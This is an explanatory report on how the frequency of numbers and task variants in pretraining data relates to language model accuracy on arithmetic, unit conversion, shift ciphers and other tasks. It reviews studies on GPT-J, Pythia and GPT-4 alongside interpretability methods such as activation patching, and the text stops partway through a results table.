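# What pretraining frequency reveals about how language models implement abilities they were not trained for

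## Language models, untaught abilities and the search for mechanisms

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models can multiply numbers, decode simple ciphers and convert temperatures, although they gained most of their abilities by being trained to predict text. They are often more accurate at such tasks when the particular numbers, or the particular version of the task, are more common in the training text. Researchers have used this pattern as evidence about what happens inside the models, especially whether a model works out an answer or reproduces something from its training.

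### Prediction, tokens and prompts

Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Training starts with a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It repeats this across the whole corpus, and the procedure is the same for recipes, court rulings and pages of sums.

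Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. If the developer has released the training corpus, they can also count how often a word or number occurs in it. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's corpus, but the non-profit group EleutherAI trained its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English documents. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) chose those models for *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* because their corpus was public.

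Many models go through a second phase of training, instruction tuning, which trains them to answer the way people want an assistant to. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) left this phase out of their analysis because next-word prediction took up far more of the training, and they conjectured that next-word prediction did more to shape the models of 2023.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and a user sets a task by writing a prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) gives a prompt with two solved sums, "15 + 85 = 100" and "65 + 12 = 77", followed by "43 + 90 =", which the model has to complete. Brown and colleagues usually supplied between 10 and 100 examples. They compared this with one-shot prompting, which uses a single example, and zero-shot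 prompting, which uses only an instruction. On two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored 19.8% zero-shot, 27.4% one-shot and 29.2% few-shot. A model may learn something new from the examples, or the examples may only indicate which of its existing abilities the user wants. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave both possibilities open.

### Abilities that nobody set as a target

Multiplication is one of three recurring examples in this report. GPT-3's score of 29.2% is low by current standards, but nobody had built a multiplier into the network, and guessing would almost never give the correct three- or four-digit product.

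Another example is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. People in online puzzle groups write hints in rot-13 so that no one reads them by accident. When McCoy and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the line "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg", it correctly returned "Well, if they don't come, so be it".

The last is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which requires multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. For an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4.

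As a working definition, an incidental ability is one that appears in a model although nobody set it as a training target. The training corpus may still contain examples of the task. Internet text, for instance, includes many temperature conversions and plenty of rot-13. The definition therefore covers abilities that a model could have acquired in several different ways.

Brown and colleagues made a spot check for whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers to the three-digit problems in their test. They searched its training data for each problem in two forms, one with a plus or minus sign and one with the word "plus" or "minus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, so the researchers inferred that the model was attempting the computation rather than recalling a table.

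The check makes wholesale memorisation of three-digit sums unlikely, although it would have missed sums in tables or other wordings. It also doesn't show how the answers were computed. At least three kinds of computation are possible. A general procedure, such as long multiplication, works the same way on every input. Lookup returns a stored answer for one particular input. A heuristic helps with part of the problem or with some of the inputs. For instance, 4 × 8 alone gives the final digit of 24 × 18. A model may combine all three, and its test score does not show which it used.

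### What a mechanistic explanation describes

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways of studying a model. Behavioural work treats the model as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs, while mechanistic work examines the internal computations that turn inputs into outputs. Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a type of neural network with a fairly regular layout, and mechanistic explanations refer to the parts of a transformer.

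A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers that training has fitted to that token. In the largest GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for the total after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

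h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream's total at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can split this total into the contributions of individual components and examine each one.

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head assigns weights to the available positions and adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the position's list of numbers by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the intermediate list are its neurons. In a prompt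 such as "24 times 18 =", attention has to bring information about the two numbers to the same position before any MLP can combine them.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also study features, which are patterns across many neurons or across the residual stream that each correspond to one concept and affect the output when changed.

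A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that experiments have shown to carry out a particular computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reserves the word for the minimal set responsible for a task. The looser definition is closer to what researchers measure, because they typically test whether a set is sufficient and don't claim that it is the smallest, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

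Barez and colleagues also distinguish circuits for a capability from circuits for a single prompt. To find a circuit for a capability, researchers define the capability by a set of questions and look for components that reproduce the model's performance on that set. The choice of questions matters a good deal. If researchers find a "multiplication circuit" using only common numbers, they don't know whether it also multiplies rare ones until they test it.

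### Ablation and patching

Finding information inside a model is easier than showing that the model uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the field moved from asking whether a network encodes some property, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking which algorithm connects input and output. Testing whether a component causes a behaviour requires an intervention, and researchers rely on two related kinds.

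In ablation, the experimenter disables a component of the model by replacing its output with zeros or its average value, then checks whether the behaviour breaks down. The test is imprecise because a component may carry several kinds of information at once, and the rest of the network may never receive an all-zero output in normal use.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, which are the numbers the model's components output. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "Rome" to "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones deal with the landmark. The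 two prompts share the same language and grammar, so patching components that handle only those has no effect.

Patching is precise, but it detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching activations from "23 times 18" into a run on "24 times 18" would point to components that depend on the first number. It would miss a component that represents only that the task is multiplication.

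The direction of the patch also changes what the result supports. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting normal activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If the behaviour requires both component A and component B, spoiling either one breaks it but restoring only one does not repair it, so only the necessity test finds them. If either component is enough on its own, only the sufficiency test finds them. Real models contain components that can replace each other in this way, so an ablation can make an important component look minor. When researchers disable certain attention heads, others that are normally idle begin to perform the same function, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups restored about 70% of the lost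 effect.

Results depend on technical choices too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure of success or the way the prompt is altered could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions behind any ablation test of a circuit, including which replacement values to use and which token positions to alter, and notes that earlier studies combined them in many ways. A patching result also supports claims only about the kind of prompt used in the experiment. Even so, a circuit that passes several of these tests has much better support than a guess based on the model's answers.

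### What a system computes and how it computes it

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of description, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying where necessary. The implementation level describes what physically carries out the algorithm. The same algorithm may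 be carried out by the register's wires and transistors or by a child with a pencil.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely. Several algorithms can perform the same computation, so a correct total does not show which steps produced it.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They place the training objective (next-token prediction) at the computational level, the model's representations and processes at the algorithmic level, and its neurons and circuits at the implementation level. They concede that the last two levels are less distinct in neural networks. A good account of a circuit usually covers both, since it describes the parts and the steps they carry out.

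Evidence about frequency bears first on the computational level. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict Internet text should do better on whatever is common in that text, even in tasks like rot-13, where the rule fixes the answer and probability should be irrelevant. They argue that a model doing mathematics should be treated as a next-word predictor that someone is using for mathematics, which makes frequency effects unsurprising. But their reasoning concerns the problem that training poses, and they explicitly do not claim that the model carries out the probability calculation in their analysis.

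Other researchers use the same kind of evidence to argue about the algorithm. Marr gave a reason to think this can work when he observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Long multiplication takes the same steps for 23 as for 24, however often people write either number, but a store of memorised products would have gaps wherever the corpus had few examples.

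Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by the less common 23. They argue that a model that had learned to reason should not do significantly worse on less frequent numbers. The central question is what computation produces this gap. The model might have stored more products of 24, it might rely on heuristics that work better for 24, or it might use one general procedure for both numbers but start from a less accurate embedding of 23. All three would lower accuracy on 23, but they predict different experimental results. If the model uses one general procedure, disabling its components should reduce accuracy on both numbers, whereas removing a stored product of 24 should leave the products of 23 intact.

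## Number frequency and accuracy in arithmetic

The accuracy gap of more than 20 points between 23 and 24 is one comparison from a study of eleven tasks by Razeghi and colleagues. In their example, GPT-J-6B correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18 but answered 462 instead of 414 for 23 × 18. To find out whether the model was generally more accurate on common numbers, they counted how often numbers appear in the Pile and compared those counts with its accuracy.

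### Counting numbers in the corpus

Razeghi and colleagues describe each test item by its input terms, x1 and x2, and its correct answer, y. For "What is 23 times 18?" these are 23, 18 and 414. They define term frequency, ω, as the number of times a chosen set of these terms occurs in the pretraining corpus, and for arithmetic they use three versions of it:

- ω{x1} is how often one operand, here 23, occurs anywhere in the corpus.
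- ω{x1, x2} is how often both operands, 23 and 18, occur within a window of five words.
- ω{x1, y} is how often the first operand and the answer, 23 and 414, occur within a window of five words.

The order of the terms doesn't matter, so 23 followed by 18 counts the same as 18 followed by 23. In unit conversions, the unit is also a term, so for converting 24 hours to minutes, the researchers counted how often 24 occurs near "hours".

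These counts all include numbers from text that isn't about arithmetic. A 24 may be a date, a price or a page number, and 23 may appear near 414 in a list of bus routes. A count of worked examples of 23 × 18 would be a separate and presumably far smaller number.

### The performance gap

To summarise how accuracy varies with frequency, Razeghi and colleagues define the performance gap:

Δ = (mean accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms) − (mean accuracy on the least frequent tenth)

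For multiplication, the researchers asked GPT-J to multiply each first operand from 0 to 99 by every number from 1 to 50. They repeated this with five random selections of solved examples in the prompt and averaged the results. Then they ranked the 100 first operands by ω{x1}, the number of times each occurs in the Pile, so the top tenth contains the ten most frequent numbers and the bottom tenth the ten least frequent.

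With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the ten most common numbers than on the ten least common. Since accuracy can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, GPT-J must have scored at least 77.6% on the common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rare ones.

For the other two counts, the researchers ranked pairs of numbers. When they ranked by how often the first operand occurs near the answer, the accuracy gap between the top and bottom tenths was 89.9 points for the same problems. Accuracy was therefore at least 89.9% in the top tenth and at most 10.1% in the bottom tenth.

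### Eleven tasks and their results

Razeghi and colleagues ran the full set of tasks on GPT-J and repeated the arithmetic on the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. Addition and multiplication had 5,000 problems each. Two further tasks used the same problems but replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. The other seven tasks were conversions between units of time, ranging from minutes-to-seconds to decades-to-years, with at most 100 numbers each. The prompts contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples.

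The researchers took their operands from the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus because they expected a model to represent those reliably. The study therefore compares very common numbers with somewhat less common ones.

The table gives some of Razeghi and colleagues' results for GPT-J. For the conversions, the first gap is based on ranking numbers by how often they occur near the unit, and the second on ranking them by how often they occur near both the unit and the answer.

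| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by operand (points) | Gap by operand and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
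| Multiplication written with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4 | 82.7 | 48.5 |
| Months to weeks | 16 | 84.5 | 43.4 | 30.3 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In almost every task, accuracy was higher for numbers that were common in the pretraining data. The clearest exception is converting decades to years, where GPT-J made no errors when given 16 examples. Razeghi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which only requires appending a zero, but they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong terms in the pretraining data.

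Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) reran the arithmetic experiments for the conference version of the paper, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, with both operands running from 0 to 99 (10,000 problems per task). They also changed the software that splits the corpus into words. With two examples, multiplication accuracy was 25.5%, and the gap between frequent and rare terms was 69.2 points when frequency was measured by single operand and 87.0 when measured by operand and answer together. Addition accuracy was 80.6%, with corresponding gaps of 29.2 and 44.5 points. Both versions of the paper show the same pattern, but their figures are not interchangeable.

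### Why gaps are hard to compare across tasks

The performance gap shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so the gaps of 77.6 for multiplication and 16.8 for addition don't establish that frequency matters much more for multiplication.

When overall accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%, arithmetic limits the size of the gap. If a model answers correctly on the most common tenth of numbers and nowhere else, its overall accuracy is 10% and its gap is 100 points. If its overall accuracy A is below 10%, the gap cannot exceed 10 × A, so at 3.1% accuracy the largest possible gap is 31 points. Likewise, if A is above 90%, the gap cannot exceed 10 × (100 − A). GPT-J was 100% accurate at converting decades to years with 16 examples, so its gap there had to be zero, whatever it was doing internally.

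Gaps also become compressed before they reach these limits. Suppose rarity divides the odds of a correct answer by nine. A model that scores 75% on common numbers, or three right answers for each wrong one, will score 25% on rare numbers, a gap of 50 points. A model that scores 99% on common numbers will score 91.7% on rare ones, a gap of only 7.3 points. Addition accuracy, at 88.2%, is high enough for this to matter. When Razeghi and colleagues used larger second operands, addition accuracy fell by 7.6 points and the gap by single operand rose from 16.8 to 29.2 points, as one would expect if the ceiling had reduced the earlier gap. The change in counting method may have contributed too.

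The limits also affect how to interpret changes within one task. Razeghi and colleagues observe that gaps tended to grow as they added solved examples, and infer that accuracy improved mainly on frequent items. This describes the results correctly, since an equal improvement on all numbers would have left the gap unchanged. But for multiplication written with "#", accuracy with two examples was only 3.1%, which made a gap of 39.6 points impossible. Some of the growth therefore reflects higher overall accuracy, which allows a larger gap.

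Tasks with similar accuracy are fairer to compare. Accuracy was 30.1% for converting months to weeks with two examples and 31.9% for converting years to months with four. The gap in accuracy between frequent and rare number-unit pairs was 8.5 points in the first task and 64.8 in the second. A month isn't a whole number of weeks, so GPT-J may have had trouble inferring which conversion factor the test used, which would affect every number alike. However, each gap compares ten or fewer numbers at each end of the frequency range, so a few unusual numbers could shift it considerably.

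### Model size and training time

The two GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J. Their correct answers were also concentrated on common numbers, though Razeghi and colleagues saw a much weaker effect. Three models can't show much about the effect of size, and GPT-J differed from the other two in more than size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) provided a cleaner comparison in *Pythia* by training models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same text in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints of each model.

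For multiplication, Biderman and colleagues followed the earlier design, with first operands from 0 to 99 and second operands from 1 to 50. When they put solved examples in the prompt, they chose ones whose digits differed from the operand under test. They also changed the counting method. For each checkpoint, they counted number occurrences only in the text that the model had processed by that step, because a count over the whole corpus would include text that a half-trained model had not yet processed. They used the models trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, from which they had removed near-identical documents.

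With four solved examples in the prompt, Biderman and colleagues measured these gaps, in percentage points, for models with 160 million (160M) to 12 billion (12B) weights:

| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
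| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The two larger models ended with gaps close to GPT-J's, while the gaps of the two smaller ones stayed below 13 points. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the correlation between frequency and accuracy is an emergent property of larger models, meaning one that smaller models lack. But they also report that the smaller models rarely produced correct answers, even with 16 examples. A model that gets almost every problem wrong can't have a large gap, so the small gaps may only reflect a lack of ability. At the end of training, the 2.8B model had a gap of 66.0 points with four examples but only 4.0 with none. It is more likely that the model answered very few problems correctly without examples than that removing them made it less sensitive to frequency.

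Biderman and colleagues' multiplication figures fit a gradual increase in the correlation between number frequency and accuracy better than a phase change. They describe a phase change after step 65,000, with no correlation at earlier checkpoints, but by step 39,000 the 2.8B and 12B models already had accuracy gaps of about 30 points. The 12B model's gap rose at every later measurement.

All the models had the same corpus and nearly the same design, so differences in training data cannot explain the differences between sizes. But the test problems were much the same as before. If problems with common numbers are also easier, a model that learns easy problems first would show a growing gap even if number frequency had no effect.

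### Other differences between common and rare numbers

Common numbers differ from rare ones in several other ways that could affect accuracy. Neither Razeghi et al. nor Biderman et al. separated the effects of these differences from the effect of frequency.

Number size may partly explain the link between frequency and accuracy. Small numbers tend to be common. Of the integers with up to six digits that the researchers counted, all 100 below 100 are among the 200 most frequent in the corpus. Multiplying by a small number is also easier, because the answer has fewer digits and fewer carries. Size did seem to matter for GPT-J, whose multiplication accuracy fell from 35.9% to 25.5% when Razeghi and colleagues raised the maximum second operand from 50 to 99. But size cannot explain the original example, in which GPT-J did worse on 23 than on 24.

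Roundness is a second confound. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text because people round, and multiplying by them mostly means multiplying by one digit and adding a zero. GPT-J's perfect score on converting decades to years shows that it could learn to add the zero from a prompt. If round numbers make up much of the most frequent tenth, the accuracy gap partly reflects the difference between round numbers and others.

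Divisibility may help models multiply by 24 in particular. Every multiple of 24 is even, so it can end in only five digits, while a multiple of 23 can end in any of ten. A model guessing among the possible last digits would be right twice as often for 24. Products of 24 also tend to be the answers to more multiplication problems. For example, 24 × 18 = 432, which has 20 divisors, while 23 × 18 = 414, which has 12. Even a corpus with equal numbers of examples of every multiplication would contain 432 as an answer more often than 414.

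Tokenization is a different kind of explanation because it is partly a result of frequency. Many language models use a tokenizer that builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text, so a common number gets its own token while a rare one may be split into several. The operands in these tests are probably common enough to be single tokens, but the answers go up to 4,950, so some would be one token and others two or more. Tokenization could therefore make common answers easier to produce even if the model hasn't seen more sums that lead to them. The relevant frequency is that in the text used to build the tokenizer, which was the Pile for Biderman and colleagues but may be some other collection in general.

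These properties could also explain why the gap for multiplication was larger when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often an operand occurs near its answer. Their second operands included 1, 2 and 10. The numbers 20 and 40 occur close together for many reasons unrelated to multiplication, and 20 × 2 is an easy problem, so this ranking may put many easy problems in the top tenth.

To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers could compare numbers that have the same last digit and are similar in size and number of divisors, but differ in how often they occur in the corpus. With only 100 operands, few such pairs exist. Training a model on altered text would be a stronger test, because it would change how often a number occurs without changing how difficult it is to do arithmetic with that number.

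### Rare numbers that occur millions of times

Razeghi and colleagues raise the possibility that models are less accurate on rarer numbers because their embeddings of those numbers are poor. They doubt it, because even the least frequent numbers in their tests occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times. They add that recognising numbers is a prerequisite for numerical reasoning, so a failure of recognition would still be a failure of reasoning.

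The second reply settles what to call the failure but not where in the model it happens. The first is stronger, although an embedding good enough for writing dates and prices might still be too imprecise for multiplication. The high counts also make it less likely that exposure to the number alone limits accuracy. If 23 occurs millions of times and GPT-J still multiplies it badly, the cause is less likely to be a shortage of text containing 23 than a shortage of multiplications by 23, or some property of 23 that makes the problems harder.

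Razeghi and colleagues also tested whether memorised answers could explain the effect. They confirmed that accuracy was higher on problems whose two operands and answer occur together more often. They then removed the problems with an average accuracy above 85%, which they treated as probably memorised. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the frequency of single operands and of operand pairs, so they concluded that memorisation alone does not explain the effect.

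This makes it unlikely that a small set of firmly memorised answers produced the whole pattern. But the 85% threshold is a rough criterion, because it removes problems that GPT-J could compute reliably along with those it had memorised, and it keeps memorised answers that the model retrieved with only some prompts.

The result also shows a limit of earlier checks for memorisation. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for whole sums. That kind of search would miss the pattern Razeghi and colleagues found, in which accuracy varied even with the frequency of a single number.

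Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have eliminated every confounder that influences both frequency and accuracy. They recommend experiments that intervene during training. They also write that a performance gap of zero may be a necessary condition for reasoning but would probably be insufficient to establish it, partly because reasoning has no settled definition.

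A model that uses one general procedure can still be less accurate on rare numbers than on common ones. If it occasionally makes a mistake at each step, it will do worse on problems with more steps, and a gap will appear if those problems contain rarer numbers. Requiring a zero gap is therefore reasonable only when the common and rare numbers are equally difficult.

### Snoopy and the missing repetitions

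Repeating the analysis requires a searchable copy of the corpus and enough computing power to run the models. Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues (2022) greatly reduced these requirements for the Pile with *Snoopy*, a website that combines counts of terms, alone and near one another, with stored results of the EleutherAI models on more than 20 benchmarks, including tests of common sense and question answering. Users can select terms in a test item, look up their frequency and plot it against accuracy for different model sizes and numbers of solved examples. This makes correlations quick to find, but they are subject to the same confounders as those in the original study.

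GPT-J dates from 2021 and the Pythia models from 2023. Both are far behind current systems, so their scores on two-digit multiplication don't show how well newer models perform. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the arithmetic analysis on OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, two generations of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases their training text.

Recent studies have compared corpus counts with model behaviour outside arithmetic. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) estimated how often pairs such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" occur in the training text of OLMo-7B and GPT-J from measurements of the models' internal representations. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often years occur with words such as "was" and "will" in OLMo 2's training data and found that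 the models' predictions matched the counts better than random baselines did. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) is about how models learn to compare entities. These results cannot replace a test of arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer even for numbers that the model has rarely seen together.

*The COUNT* (2026) now provides the materials for repeating this work, with counts of word sequences from all of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3. A new study would probably need harder problems than two-digit multiplication, because a model that gets nearly all of them right can't show a measurable gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers. Longer numbers would lower accuracy and make it easier to find operands that match in size and divisibility but differ in frequency.

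## Common and rare variants of the same task

Tests that vary the numbers can't easily separate frequency from difficulty, because common numbers such as 20 are often also easy. Another kind of experiment keeps the inputs the same and changes the task. For example, a model can sort a list of words alphabetically and then sort the same list in reverse alphabetical order. The words are equally common in both tests, but people ask for reverse alphabetical order far less often.

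McCoy and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a smaller OpenAI model. Both were usually much more accurate on the common variant of a task. The models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are still a useful test of whether a task's frequency matters when the inputs stay fixed.

### How task frequency differs from term frequency

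Task frequency is how often the pretraining corpus contains examples or descriptions of a task or one of its variants. McCoy and colleagues use a related term, "task probability", for the chance that a random sample of text illustrates the task. Term frequency doesn't depend on the task. The number 328 is equally common whether a model has to compute (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31. But text contains many examples of the first formula, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and few of the second, which has no special use.

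Task frequency and input frequency may also affect accuracy differently. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with little experience of a task has noisier estimates of which answers fit which inputs. They expected rare tasks to reduce accuracy more reliably than rare inputs, because neural networks usually handle new examples of a familiar task well and new tasks less well. In their tests, input probability had little or no effect on accuracy for most tasks. The arithmetic results of Razeghi and colleagues are an exception.

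Researchers can also keep the task the same and vary how common the tokens are. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens by copying the token that followed the current one the first time. All the tokens in a sequence come from the same frequency band of the Pile, so the experimenters can replace common tokens with rare ones without changing the task. But rare tokens differ from common ones in other ways, such as being longer and more often capitalised. Changing the task instead of the tokens avoids this problem, but the two tasks may not be equally difficult.

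### Counting tasks in a corpus

Temperature conversions are harder to count in a corpus than a string such as "24", because text rarely labels them. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted phrases that people use to name a task, mainly in C4, a public collection of web text.

For shift ciphers, they searched C4 for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", every name from "rot-1" to "rot-25", and phrases such as "the next letter in the alphabet". They checked the results by hand and discarded false matches, including a gene called ROT2. They counted each document once, whether or not it contained encoded text.

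Searching for encoded words directly produced too many false matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place in the alphabet gives "rsno", which occurs in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

For Pig Latin, a playful way of disguising English words, they examined every passage in C4 and the Pile that contained the phrase "pig latin". For sorting, they counted phrases such as "in alphabetical order". They report no counts for acronyms or linear functions, and rely instead on the more informal observation that one variant is common and the other is not.

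These counts miss text that uses a task without naming it, such as an unlabelled puzzle hint in rot-13 or an index in alphabetical order. This affects the usual variant of a task more than the others, because people have less reason to name it. The counts also give a passing mention the same weight as a page of worked examples, although a model probably learns much more from the examples. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

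OpenAI has not released the training text of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so C4 and the Pile serve as substitutes. McCoy and colleagues also tested OLMo, whose corpus is public, but it scored 0% on most of the tasks, which left no differences in accuracy to explain.

Errors of this sort matter less when the difference in frequency is large. If one variant appears to be 150 times as common as another, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the same variant would still be more common. A much smaller error could reverse the order of two variants with 46 and 26 mentions.

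Researchers can avoid counting how often a task occurs in the training text by adding the task themselves. Because a natural task can be worded in many ways, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserts examples of an artificial task, one unlikely to occur in ordinary text, at a chosen frequency.

### Decoding 25 shift ciphers

Shift ciphers suit this kind of test because the same procedure, moving each letter back n places, decodes all 25 of them. Three are much more common in C4 than the others. Rot-13 is a convention in online forums, rot-3 is the cipher Julius Caesar used, and rot-1 is the simplest example.

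McCoy and colleagues tested each shift on the same 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. The prompt named the shift and gave an example of a sentence with its encoded version. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original sentence exactly, apart from any surrounding quotation marks. GPT-4 did well on the three common shifts and failed almost completely on the rest:

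| Shift | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 76 |
| 13 | 21 | 51 |
| Each of the other 21 | 0 | below 3 |

The most informative result is that GPT-4 decoded about four fifths of the sentences in rot-1 and rot-3 but almost none in rot-2. The amount of counting does not explain this gap, since a shift of two should be no harder than a shift of three. A general procedure that worked equally well for every shift would not produce this pattern.

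The models' limited access to individual letters can't explain it either. A token often contains several letters, so McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%.

The scoring method exaggerates the differences, because a single wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of decoding a 38-letter sentence perfectly is then p³⁸, which is 46% when p is 0.98 but 2% when p is 0.90. A moderate loss of accuracy per letter could therefore look like a total failure.

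Some of GPT-4's mistakes fit this account better than others. For the rot-2 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it", it returned "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which recovers several words. For the rot-8 version of "But this time, there may also be another reason", it returned "Say what you, think and then be silent", which has so little in common with the original that a few slips in an otherwise sound procedure cannot explain it.

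GPT-4 decoded rot-13 less accurately than rot-1 or rot-3, even though rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Rot-13 occurs mostly in online forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 occur mostly in text that explains ciphers.

The kind of document could also matter because an explanation of a cipher usually shows a message next to its encoded version, whereas a forum hint in rot-13 hides the answer. Forums may therefore contain a lot of rot-13 but few pairs from which a model could learn to decode it. Small shifts might also be slightly easier to decode once a model has had enough practice. Neither idea explains why GPT-3.5 could decode some rot-13 but no rot-1 or rot-3.

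The 2024 version of the study added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at rot-13 for every model except Gemini 1.0, which decoded nothing. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so they suggested that it had a more general way of decoding. It was still more accurate on rot-13, so a model can apply a method to unfamiliar variants but perform better on the familiar one.

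### Pig Latin, acronyms and temperature conversion

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five other pairs of tasks that McCoy and colleagues tested. In the last pair, the two variants have similar frequencies.

| Task | More common variant | Less common variant | Estimated ratio of frequencies | Accuracy on each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Pig Latin | ending -ay | invented ending -uv | no known use of -uv | 39 and 13 |
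| Forming acronyms | first letters | second letters | not counted | 76 and 3 |
| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | not counted | 33 and 0 |
| Sorting words | alphabetical | reverse alphabetical | about 150 to 1 | 80 and 32 |
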